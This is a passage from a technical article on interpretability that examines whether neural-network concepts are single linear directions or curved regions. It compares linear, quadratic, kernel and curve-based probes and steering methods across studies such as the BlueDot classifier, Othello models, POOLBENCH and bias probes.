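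A flat boundary was enough in one of the paper's applications. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer in the records of 171,942 men, then looked in it for the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely a tumour is to spread. The network received the two scores from which doctors compute the grade, but not the grade itself. They used a linear kernel, so each region was a half-space, and accuracy on new patients ranged from 90% to 100%.

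### Directions that change from point to point

A region shows where a concept is present but not which way to move to get more of it. For that, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a local concept activation vector, the gradient of the concept density. With the Gaussian kernel it is

∇ρ(h) = (2 / (Nσ²)) × [ Σ κ(h, pᵢ)(pᵢ − h) − Σ κ(h, nᵢ)(nᵢ − h) ].

Each concept example pulls the vector towards itself and each non-concept example pushes it away, with nearby examples counting most. If we replace the Gaussian kernel with the dot product, the density becomes h·(mean of the concept examples − mean of the non-concept examples). Its gradient is the difference between the two means at every point. The ordinary difference-of-means vector is therefore a special case, and it is zero for the centred disc.

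With the Gaussian kernel, the local vector points inwards everywhere in the disc except at the centre. The gradient of the disc's logit also points inwards, so sensitivity along the local vector is positive on both sides of the disc. The share of positive sensitivities rises from 1/2 to 1.

The local vector is less reliable far from the concept. With σ = 0.25, the vector at (0.6, 0) points towards the disc, but the vector at (0.8, 0) points away from it, towards the edge of the square. The neutral texts are too far away to have much influence there, and the density rises fastest where the other texts end. Following the gradient from that point would move the text off the data without making it neutral. A wider kernel extends the influence of the concept examples but blurs the boundary.

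Averaging local directions produces a single direction again, which can miss a curved boundary. Walker builds a concept boundary vector by pairing examples from opposite sides of the boundary between two concepts. The difference within each pair, scaled to length 1, estimates the boundary's normal at that place, and the final vector is the one most similar to these normals on average. In a digit classifier, this vector raised the logit of the target digit more than a concept activation vector did for almost every pair of digits.

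On a complete circle, though, the normals point in every direction and cancel, so no vector fits better than any other. If the examples cover only half the circle, the best vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the normals, compared with 1 for a flat boundary. The method can therefore handle a moderately curved boundary but not a closed one.

### Reading the shape of a class from a quadratic probe

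A quadratic probe adds squares and products of activations to the linear score:

q(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b.

The matrix A is symmetric. Its diagonal entries multiply the squares, and each off-diagonal entry contributes half the weight of a product. An analyst can train the quadratic probe as a linear probe on a list of features expanded to include these squares and products.

The eigenvalues of A describe the shape of the boundary. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Along an eigenvector of length 1, the quadratic part of the score at distance t from the origin is λt². If λ is negative, the score falls on both sides of some middle point, and if λ is positive, it rises on both sides. If λ is zero, only the linear term can change the score along that direction.

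| Class | Score | Eigenvalues of A | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral in tone and formality | 1/16 − h₁² − h₂² | −1, −1 | ball |
| Neutral in tone | 1/16 − h₁² | −1, 0 | band |
| XOR | −h₁h₂ | −½, ½ | saddle |
| Positive in tone | h₁ | 0, 0 | half-plane |

For XOR, the quadratic probe's eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue lies along the diagonal through the two quadrants with the concept, and the one with the negative eigenvalue lies along the diagonal through the two quadrants without it. No linear probe could find these axes.

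In a quadratic probe, the linear weights w are not a concept direction. If the disc's centre moves to (0.5, 0), the score becomes −h₁² − h₂² + h₁ − 0.1875. A is unchanged, but w changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), even though the class still has no preferred direction. When A is invertible, w and A together give the centre of the shape, −½A⁻¹w, which here is (0.5, 0). The direction that raises the score fastest is 2Ah + w. For the centred disc this is −2h, which points towards the centre from anywhere in the square, including the point (0.8, 0) where the density gradient failed.

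In a real layer, A might have two strongly negative eigenvalues and hundreds close to zero. The concept would then occupy a disc in the plane spanned by the two corresponding eigenvectors and hardly depend on the other dimensions. The sizes of the eigenvalues depend on the units of measurement. For example, multiplying h₂ by 10 stretches the disc into an ellipse and changes the second eigenvalue from −1 to −0.01. But by Sylvester's law of inertia, an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change how many eigenvalues are negative, zero or positive, so it can't turn a ball into a band or a saddle.

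Quadratic probes can also miss a concept. By the LEACE theorem, a linear predictor does better than a constant only if the class means differ. Applied to the expanded features, the theorem implies that a quadratic predictor does better than a constant only if the classes differ in mean or covariance. Suppose we cut a circular cloud of texts into six equal slices, like a pie, and the concept is present only in alternate slices. The two classes then have the same mean and covariance matrix, so the best quadratic probe is a constant. A quadratic probe also can't isolate many scattered patches, because the region where its score is positive has at most two pieces, while a Gaussian-kernel region can have more.

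The other drawback of a quadratic probe is its size, because a wide layer has many squares and products. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared linear and quadratic probes on Pythia, a family of small language models, by probing whether words were singular or plural. With 512 units, the linear probe had 513 parameters and trained in 38 seconds, while the quadratic probe had 131,841 and took 44 minutes. The quadratic probe's balanced accuracy was no better, at 91.7% compared with 91.9% for the linear probe. With 768 units, the quadratic probe did not finish within their computing budget.

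Their cheaper version restricts A to a few products of linear scores. With one product, the score is

α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + b,

where α, u₀ and v₀ are adjustable numbers and u and v are adjustable vectors. Lee and Kondor call this a rank-1 probe. At 5,120 units it needs 15,364 parameters instead of more than 13 million. One product can contribute at most one negative and one positive eigenvalue, so it can represent a band or a saddle but not a disc. A disc needs two products, and a ball in k dimensions needs k.

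### Why polynomials

Lee and Kondor argue for adding polynomials to a probe, rather than other curved functions such as sines or Gaussian bumps, because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. They consider two networks that have last hidden layers of the same size and give identical output scores for every input. If neither layer has redundant dimensions, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's activations into the other's. So if a probe can read a property from one network, a probe of the same type should be able to read it from the other.

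A probe with squared terms but no product terms violates this requirement. As we saw earlier, it fails on XOR in the original coordinates. Rotating the plane by 45° turns the product h₁h₂ into half the difference between the squares of the new coordinates, so the same type of probe succeeds even though the layer encodes the same information.

The theorem concerns sets of continuous scores that form a finite-dimensional linear space, so every score in the set is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. The set must also be stable, meaning that if it contains a score f(h), it contains f(Bh + c) for every invertible matrix B and every shift c. Lee and Kondor prove that such a set either contains only the zero function or consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes and degree 2 gives quadratic ones, and no other such set lies between them.

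The case of a single activation t shows why other functions are excluded. Shifting t causes no problem for sines and exponentials, since sin(t + c), for example, is a weighted sum of sin t and cos t. But rescaling t produces sin 2t, sin 3t and so on, and no finite list of functions can give them all as weighted sums. Powers of t can be both shifted and rescaled, because (at + c)² contains only t², t and a constant. With several activations, mixing the coordinates also produces the other terms of the same degree. For example, replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ in h₁² produces the product h₁h₂.

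The theorem does not cover concept activation regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a weaker form of stability for kernels that depend only on distance, in which rotating, reflecting or shifting the feature space leaves their explanations unchanged. But stretching one axis changes the distances and can change the region. The Gaussian kernel also corresponds to infinitely many features, while the theorem requires a finite list.

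The theorem's conditions also exclude other reasonable probes. Neural networks with ten hidden units are stable under affine maps, because their first layer can absorb the change of coordinates, but they do not form a linear space, since the sum of two such networks may need twenty units. The rank-1 probes do not form a linear space either, because adding two of them generally gives a rank-2 probe.

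The theorem also describes which scores are available, but doesn't determine which one training will produce. If training penalises large weights, changing coordinates can alter the fitted probe even within a stable family. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the exact affine relation holds only for the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may have different symmetries, which could justify different probes.

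### Tests on synthetic data and on word pairs

Lee and Kondor first tested cases where they knew what polynomial degree the probe needed. They embedded an XOR pattern in 64 dimensions, where linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 50.1% and quadratic probes 100%. They also arranged 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times around a circle, so this pattern needs degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N scored between 98.5% and 99.5% on new points.

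Lee and Kondor's main test on language models was subject–verb agreement in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. A subject and a verb agree in number if both are singular or both are plural, which is the XOR pattern with the labels reversed. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied each one to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained several classifiers to predict agreement, some from these scores and some directly from the activations.

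| AUC for agreement | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the 60 scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic, on the 60 scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Rank-1, on the 60 scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Linear, on raw activations | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Bilinear, on raw activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 AUC points. The full quadratic probe includes every rank-1 probe as a special case, but it did worse because it overfitted. It had weights on 1,830 squares and products, fitted to 4,000 training pairs, and its training AUC was at least 0.995 in every model. A richer probe can therefore score lower on new data even when the concept is exactly quadratic.

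The linear probes did better than chance, although a perfectly balanced XOR pattern would have limited them to 0.5. One possible reason is that singular words were more common than plural ones. Most agreeing pairs would then be singular on both sides, and a linear score that counts singular words would rank those pairs above the mixed ones.

Most of the gain comes from using the 60 scores, which come from probes that had already learned grammatical number from labelled words. On raw activations, the bilinear classifier, which uses products of subject and verb activations, beat the linear one by only 2.6 to 8.7 points. This bilinear classifier may have been a weak baseline. In a related experiment on the largest model, it multiplied only matching coordinates of the two words, which depends on the axes in the way the theorem rules out.

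In that experiment, a fixed rule that thresholded the number scores, with no trained quadratic step, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.5%. A linear classifier on the scores reached 70.5%, and a quadratic one reached 86.3%. Singular and plural are thus close to linear in each word's activations, and the curvature comes from comparing two words.

Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from different sentences, so that a classifier could not exploit clues from a shared sentence. The network never processed the two words together, so it could not have computed whether they agreed. The experiment shows that quadratic probes are good at combining linear features, but it is not evidence that the network represents agreement as a curved class. For properties of single words that combined three grammatical features, such as a singular noun that is the subject, quadratic probes added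 only 0.2 to 2.0 AUC points.

### Steering along a curve

Regions and quadratic probes help detect a concept, but steering requires a path. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) studies such paths in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. The researchers wrote five ordered descriptions for each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five images from the same initial noise, so that differences between the activations came mainly from the description.

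Of the five groups of activations, the middle ones lay off the straight line between the two ends. If the concept were a direction, all five would lie along that line. Steering along the line tended to leave the image unchanged for a while and then switch it abruptly to the other extreme.

Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a learned curve. An encoder e converts an activation vector x into a position z = e(x) on the curve, and a function γ converts a position back into a point in feature space. To steer by an amount α, the method adds the displacement

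γ(z + α) − γ(z).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the displacement is αw, which is ordinary steering. On a bent curve, the same α moves activations in different directions depending on where they start. For small α, the displacement is roughly α times the curve's tangent, so this too is a local direction. Butt and colleagues model each coordinate of γ as its own smooth function of z, using a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, and add a penalty that keeps the five descriptions in order.

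In the fastest configuration, which generates an image in one step, the learned curve raised directional CLIP from 0.108 to 0.170. This score measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the text. The curve also reduced FID, which measures the distance between the steered images and a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. Without refitting, the same curve also outperformed the straight direction in two slower configurations. It also extended to later stages of a concept that Butt and colleagues had withheld during training. These results show an advantage over one fixed direction, but they don't show whether the curve needs to be this flexible. Straight segments joining the five group averages would also form a bent path, and according to Butt and colleagues, earlier work on language models used splines through such averages.

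A curve suits a concept with a natural order, such as age or curliness, where the user wants to pass through the intermediate stages. With the disc of neutral texts, however, each point in the plane needs a different displacement to reach the centre. For example, the text at (0.5, 0) has to move by (−0.5, 0) and the text at (0, 0.5) by (0, −0.5). At a fixed strength α, KANSteer gives the same displacement to all activations with the same position z. Steering texts into the disc from every side therefore requires a displacement that depends on both coordinates, such as a step along −2h, the gradient of the quadratic score.

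## How often trained networks hold concepts that one direction misses

Regions, curves and quadratic probes are worth the added complexity only if trained networks contain concepts that one direction misses. Most of the disc and XOR examples so far were invented. The measured cases were less clear. Crabbé and van der Schaar's regions beat linear classifiers by only two points on birds in ResNet50, and Lee and Kondor's agreement test compared two words that the network had never processed together. Clearer examples exist, but we can't infer from them how common such concepts are.

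### A feature that fills a band

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small text classifier as a teaching puzzle. A frozen language encoder turns each short text into 384 numbers. A network with five layers of weights then outputs a probability for each of eight features: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. The network is more than 95% accurate on each. Solvers had to find the one feature that has no direction in the second hidden layer, which has 64 ReLU units, and describe how that layer stores it.

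One public solution fits a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to this layer for each of the eight features. For seven of them, both had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, about chance, and the nonlinear network reached 0.987. The layer therefore holds the information, but no single direction ranks the texts by it.

The solver then tested simpler explanations. One was that "country" is a logical combination of two other labels, such as "food or person, but not both". The solver tried XOR, AND and OR on all 21 pairs of the other labels, and the best of these 63 candidates matched the country label on only 51.2% of texts. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean was right 49.5% of the time, as we would expect if the class means nearly coincide. Texts that mention a country did tend to have shorter activation vectors, and ranking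 the texts from shortest to longest gave an AUC of 0.79.

This suggested a class near the middle of the data, so the solver fitted a quadratic probe. To keep the probe small, the solver used only the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The probe reached an AUC of 0.973. Seven of its eight eigenvalues were negative, and the largest in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. An ideal band has one negative eigenvalue and zeros elsewhere, so the fitted shape was roughly a band. The axis across the band gave an AUC of 0.944 by itself.

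That axis lay close to the direction for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. The squared projection on the food direction alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the projection shows whether a text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country, with values near zero meaning that it does.

### Magnitude coding or XOR

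This solver described "country" as stored in the magnitude of the projection. The authors of another public solution described it as an XOR with food. The two descriptions seem to conflict, especially since the first solver had found no XOR among the labels. They agree once we put the four combinations of labels in order along the food direction:

| | Far below zero | Just below zero | Just above zero | Far above zero |
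|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Country | no | yes | yes | no |
| Number of texts | 368 | 381 | 365 | 386 |

The two country groups are the two near zero on the axis. Among texts that do not mention food, moving up the axis leads from "no country" to "country". Among texts that do mention food, the same move leads from "country" to "no country". "Country" is therefore the XOR of "food" and a second condition, that the text lies in the upper half of the texts that share its "food" label. The search through pairs of labels found nothing because none of the eight labels records this second condition.

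The second solution undid the XOR by multiplying a projection by +1 for food texts and −1 for the others, after which a flat boundary reached 93% accuracy. On the food direction, the multiplication turns the four positions into far, near, near and far, all on the positive side. These are distances from zero, which the first description calls the magnitude.

The table also shows why the linear probe failed. If the four groups did not overlap along the food direction, each country text would score above only the bottom 368 of the 754 non-country texts, giving an AUC of 0.49. A single cut-off could still reach a balanced accuracy of about 75% by separating one of the two outer groups from the rest, as with the band of texts neutral in tone.

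Later layers use this coordinate. In the second solution, replacing only this coordinate with its value from another text changed the network's output accordingly. A linear probe for "country" in the same network was 99% accurate in the first hidden layer, 43% in the second and 96% in the third, because the network bends a flat boundary into a curved one and then flattens it again.

The task doesn't require this arrangement. A layer of 64 units has ample room for eight separate directions, and the four combinations of food and country are about equally common, so representing the two as related would not have helped. BlueDot published the classifier because one feature behaves unusually, so it shows that a trained network can work this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such a network.

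### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known exceptions to one-dimensional concepts in language models are circular, but a circular feature is different from a class with a circular boundary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations within each group. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another.

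Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also compute with these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activations for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with activations from a prompt about the other day.

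We need two coordinates to locate a day on the circle, because different days can have similar projections onto any one direction. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same projection onto the axis through Monday. But one direction is enough to decide whether a day is Monday. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday has a projection of 1 onto its own axis, Tuesday and Sunday have 0.62, and the rest have less, so a cut-off at 0.81 separates Monday from all the other days.

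A line can also cut off any run of adjacent days, such as the weekend. There are seven runs of each length from one to six, which makes 42 sets, or 44 with the empty set and the full week. Cover's formula gives the same number, 2 × (1 + 6 + 15). Seven days have 128 subsets, and no line in the plane of the circle can separate any of the other 84 from the remaining days. One of these is Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because their triangle crosses the segment between Tuesday and Saturday.

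Even for those 84 sets, the whole layer may contain a direction that works, since it has many dimensions outside the plane. Engels and colleagues also plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day shifted towards the previous day and the late version towards the next, so early and late alternate around the circle. As in Lee and Kondor's synthetic test, separating 14 alternating points on a circle takes a polynomial of degree 7. But each prompt contains the word "early" or "late", so some direction elsewhere in the layer probably distinguishes them.

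The disc problem would arise for a concept at the centre of the circle. For example, if phrases that name no particular day lay there, no direction in the plane would separate them from the seven days around them. The weekday experiments did not test for such a class. Engels and colleagues call the circle nonlinear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension, and linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane.

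To look for multi-dimensional features, the researchers ranked 1,000 groups of learned directions in GPT-2 by how poorly each could be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century were all among the top 28. The researchers could interpret few other groups near the top. They could not say whether multi-dimensional features are scarce, whether most of them have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them.

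### Black pieces and my pieces

In one case, a concept that seemed to need a nonlinear probe turned out to have a linear direction once it was labeled differently. Othello is a board game in which two players, Black and White, place pieces on 64 squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on lists of moves without showing it a board. They used probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and probes with a hidden layer did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a curved form.

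In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each piece as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked well.

The reason is another XOR. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A piece is black exactly when the product mt is +1. If a layer has a direction for m, that direction can separate "mine" from "theirs" on every turn, but it sorts black from white correctly on Black's turns and in reverse on White's. When positions from both turns are pooled, the correct and reversed results largely cancel. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it can convert the network's "mine" and "theirs" into the researchers' black and white.

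Changing the label in this way does not help on the food axis of the BlueDot classifier. The XOR of "country" and "food" runs no, yes, no, yes going up that axis, so it needs three cut-offs, one more than "country" needs.

A follow-up paper, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), shows that the Othello directions are not independent of one another. It confirms that the board is linearly readable, then fits a probe with fewer parts: one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that combines a square with a colour. These parts are enough to recover the separate linear probes. A direction for "D4 is mine" therefore works, but a list of such directions omits that "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" share a colour, and that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" share a square.

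### Seventeen concepts in three language models

To learn how common curved concepts are, we need to test many concepts chosen in advance rather than rely on single cases. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) tested 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The benchmark mainly compares ways of pooling, which means combining the activations for each word or word fragment in a passage into one vector. Before that comparison, Agarwal checked each concept for nonlinearity, using the average activation over the whole passage.

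Agarwal trained two probes for each concept, a logistic regression as the linear probe and a two-layer network as the nonlinear one. Most concepts had about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages, usually 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal divided the passages into five parts, trained the probes on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. A concept counted as nonlinear if the nonlinear probe's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's.

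Six concepts met this criterion in Llama and Gemma: legal formality, frustration, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity, deference and density of negation. Five met it in Mistral, where film-review sentiment fell just short with a gain of 0.027. But Agarwal also lists legal formality and density of negation among concepts on which the network did worse than the linear probe, so the evidence for those two is inconsistent.

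That leaves four fairly consistent candidates out of 17. Linear probes did reasonably well on all four, with average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.90. A single direction misses some of the information about toxicity or deference in these activations, but it doesn't fail the way it does for "country".

Both probes failed on five concepts: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation. Agarwal describes their scores as near chance and concludes that the networks represent these concepts poorly at the chosen layer. But the first four have average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.41, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. With 700 passages in each class, the standard error of an AUC at chance is about 0.015. Even 0.41 is about six standard errors below chance, so something must be reversing the probes' ranking of the two classes.

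A likely explanation is the way the passages were made. For these concepts, Agarwal made the negatives by rewriting positive passages, for example by removing the words that signal a cause. Each positive passage has a near-copy with the opposite label. Removing a few words barely changes an average over several hundred, so the two passages have similar activations. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has partly memorised the first will wrongly give the second the same label. If passages were assigned to the five parts at random, about 80% of them would be tested while their near-copy was in the training set.

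A more flexible probe memorises more, so it should do even worse, and the two-layer network did score 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe on all five concepts. If this explanation is right, the failures on causation and contrast mostly reflect the test design and the averaging, and are little evidence of how the networks store those concepts.

The easiest concepts to separate may be easy because their examples also differ in other ways. In Llama, a linear probe on average activations separated academic from non-academic tone with an AUC of 0.9998. The academic passages were abstracts of scientific papers and the others were Reddit posts, which also differ in topic, vocabulary and layout, so a direction may separate them without being a direction for tone.

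### Demographic words in six language models

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared linear and nonlinear probes with tighter controls. They studied six language models, from BERT-base, an older model with 110 million parameters, to a Qwen model with 7 billion. For each of four contrasts (gender, race, religion and age), they used pairs of sentences that differ only in an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman". They kept each pair together when dividing the data, which avoids the twin problem.

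Real texts often mention no demographic group, so the researchers included a marker in 10%, 30% or 100% of the sentences and gave any remaining sentences random labels. Six models, four contrasts and three shares make 72 settings, each with 300 sentences. In each setting, they compared logistic regression with a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a network with one hidden layer.

The nonlinear probes usually did worse than the linear probe. The median change in AUC was −0.068 for the kernel classifier and −0.015 for the network. The kernel classifier never gained more than 0.005. The network gained more than that in only four settings, three of them in BERT-base, and its largest gain was 0.035. The linear probe reliably beat chance in 69 of the 72 settings, compared with 46 for the kernel classifier and 53 for the network. Hai and Li attribute the losses to variance, because a flexible probe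 fits more of the noise when it has only 300 examples.

These results are good evidence about the drawbacks of nonlinear probes on small samples, but weaker evidence about the shapes of concepts, because a nonlinear probe had little room to improve on the linear one. In a larger sample of 680 sentences with markers, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and contrast. All the sentences had markers in 24 of the 72 settings, so the linear probe was at or near its maximum there.

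When only some sentences have markers, the random labels limit how well any probe can score. AUC is the chance that a probe correctly orders two random sentences, one from each group. If at least one has a marker, an ideal probe can order them correctly by ranking unmarked sentences in the middle. If neither has one, the probe has a 50% chance of being right. With markers in 30% of sentences, 49% of the pairs have none, so the highest possible AUC is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. The linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73, so a better probe could gain at most 0.03 to 0.08. With markers in 10% of sentences, the limit is 0.595.

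The researchers also didn't test their nonlinear probes on a class known to be curved. They tried the probes on artificial data, but only where two compact clusters formed the classes. We therefore can't tell whether the kernel classifier or the network would have found a feature like "country" with 300 examples and hundreds of dimensions.

Another result, from Hai and Li, is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. They took sentences that name an occupation but no gender, labelled each occupation as typically male or typically female, and trained a linear probe on these labels. The probe reached an AUC of 1.000 in all six models. But there were only 16 occupations, and sentences about the same one could appear in both the training and test sets. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can normally divide 16 clusters in any way, so a probe might have done equally well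 on arbitrary labels.

### The curvature ceiling

Hai and Li also derive a limit on linear probes, which they call the curvature ceiling. It applies when activations lie near a curved surface, such as a sphere. Two groups of examples can be far apart along the surface but much closer in a straight line, just as the route over the ground between two cities is longer than a straight tunnel. Only the straight-line distance helps a linear probe separate the groups.

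On a sphere of curvature κ, whose radius is 1/√κ, two points at distance r along the surface are separated by a straight line of length

(2/√κ) × sin(√κ r/2).

If two tight clusters have their centres on a sphere of curvature κ, and noise with standard deviation σ spreads each one equally in all directions, the best linear AUC is about Φ(c/(√2 σ)). Here c is the straight-line distance between the centres, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Since c can't exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ, the AUC is at most about Φ(√2/(σ√κ)).

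For example, suppose the radius and σ are both 1 and the clusters sit at opposite poles. They are 3.14 apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line, so the best linear AUC is 0.92. On a flat surface, clusters 3.14 apart would have a best linear AUC of 0.99. If the radius shrinks to 0.5 and σ stays at 1, the best linear AUC on the curved surface falls to 0.76.

In theory, a nonlinear probe can recover the difference by following the surface if the noise also stays within the surface. Hai and Li tested the more realistic case, with noise in every direction, on spheres of radius 0.5. The kernel classifier and the network did no better than the linear probe wherever the ceiling mattered. Even a classifier that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along it scored the same to within 0.002.

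This follows from the earlier result for bell-shaped classes. The two clusters have equal covariance matrices, so the best boundary between them is flat even though the surface is curved. The ceiling limits how far apart two separate clusters can be, whereas one direction fails on a disc because other data surround it. In the BlueDot layer, where the country texts lie between two groups of other texts, the quadratic probe recovered almost everything the linear one had missed.

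Hai and Li did not measure the ceiling in language models because they had no estimate of the spread σ in those models, which the formula requires. The mechanism is sound, but how much it limits real probes is unknown.

### From these samples to a general frequency

Calculating the percentage of concepts that one direction misses would require an agreed list of concepts, and none exists. The result also depends on the choice of labels. For the same Othello activations, "mine" counts as linear but "black" does not. A layer with 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each with its own direction, has 499,500 pairs, and each pair defines an XOR that may have no direction. Few people would want to study most of these XORs, but including even a small share of them could change the percentage greatly.

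Even if we count only concepts that researchers care about, the samples are small and selective. Four of the 17 concepts (24%) were nonlinear, but even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%. Agarwal's set covers word choice, syntax, register and more abstract properties of a text, but not necessarily in typical proportions. Hai and Li's 72 settings contain only four contrasts, all of which depend on explicit words, so they count as only four concepts here.

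Both studies also used only English texts and models with at most 9 billion parameters. The concepts are properties of whole sentences or passages, so the tests do not cover the intermediate quantities a network computes on the way to an answer, such as a position on the weekday circle.

The choice of layer biases the estimates towards linearity. For each model, Agarwal used the layer where linear probes did best on average. Hai and Li used the middle layer for their main comparison, without checking whether nonlinear probes would help more in other layers. Applying Agarwal's rule to the BlueDot classifier would have excluded the second hidden layer, and "country" would have counted as an ordinary linear feature.

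## What a failed or successful direction allows one to conclude

Researchers estimate how often concepts are curved by comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one trained on the same activations. Each probe can succeed or fail on new examples, and each of the four possible outcomes has more than one explanation.

### When only the nonlinear probe succeeds

A probe with hidden units can compute a concept that the network has not computed, so its success where a linear probe fails does not show that the layer stores the concept in curved form. The layer did store "country" that way in the BlueDot classifier. The probes gave the same result for the black pieces in Othello, but there the probe with hidden units was multiplying features that the network stored linearly.

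Suppose a network receives a picture of two handwritten numbers and outputs a picture of their sum. A linear probe for the sum will probably fail on layers before the one where the network adds the numbers. A powerful nonlinear probe could extract the two numbers from an earlier layer and add them itself. Its success would show only that the layer contains enough information to work out the sum, which is also true of the original picture.

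The main argument for linear probes is that the more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network. A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum can extract, and every unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity to memorise. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurs. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

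| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The thousand hidden units add 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may come from the probe's extra capacity. When the task was to find the word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

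High selectivity guards only against memorisation. A small quadratic probe has too few weights to memorise thousands of random tags, so it would be selective, but it can still multiply two features that the network never combined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

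Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy of always using the probe that performs best. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the information the activations carry about the property. A probe's average logarithmic loss is never lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss never overstates this information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex that probe is. On this view, there is no distinction between the representation encoding a property and the probe learning to predict it.

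H(T) is 0.28 bits for the disc of neutral texts. Estimating the information with a logistic probe would give zero, while a quadratic probe recovers all 0.28 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks because the best solution to one is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves much memorisation.

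However, they point out an awkward consequence of their own framework. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network. They conclude that researchers should work on defining how easily a probe can extract the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This length reflects both the effort of learning the probe and the probe's errors.

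The eight ReLU units flattened the disc's boundary without losing information, since subtracting the outputs of opposite units recovers the original two activations. The information about "neutral" is therefore 0.28 bits both before and after the layer, and a perfect probe would detect no change. A linear probe's estimate rises from zero to almost 0.28 bits because it depends on the boundary's shape.

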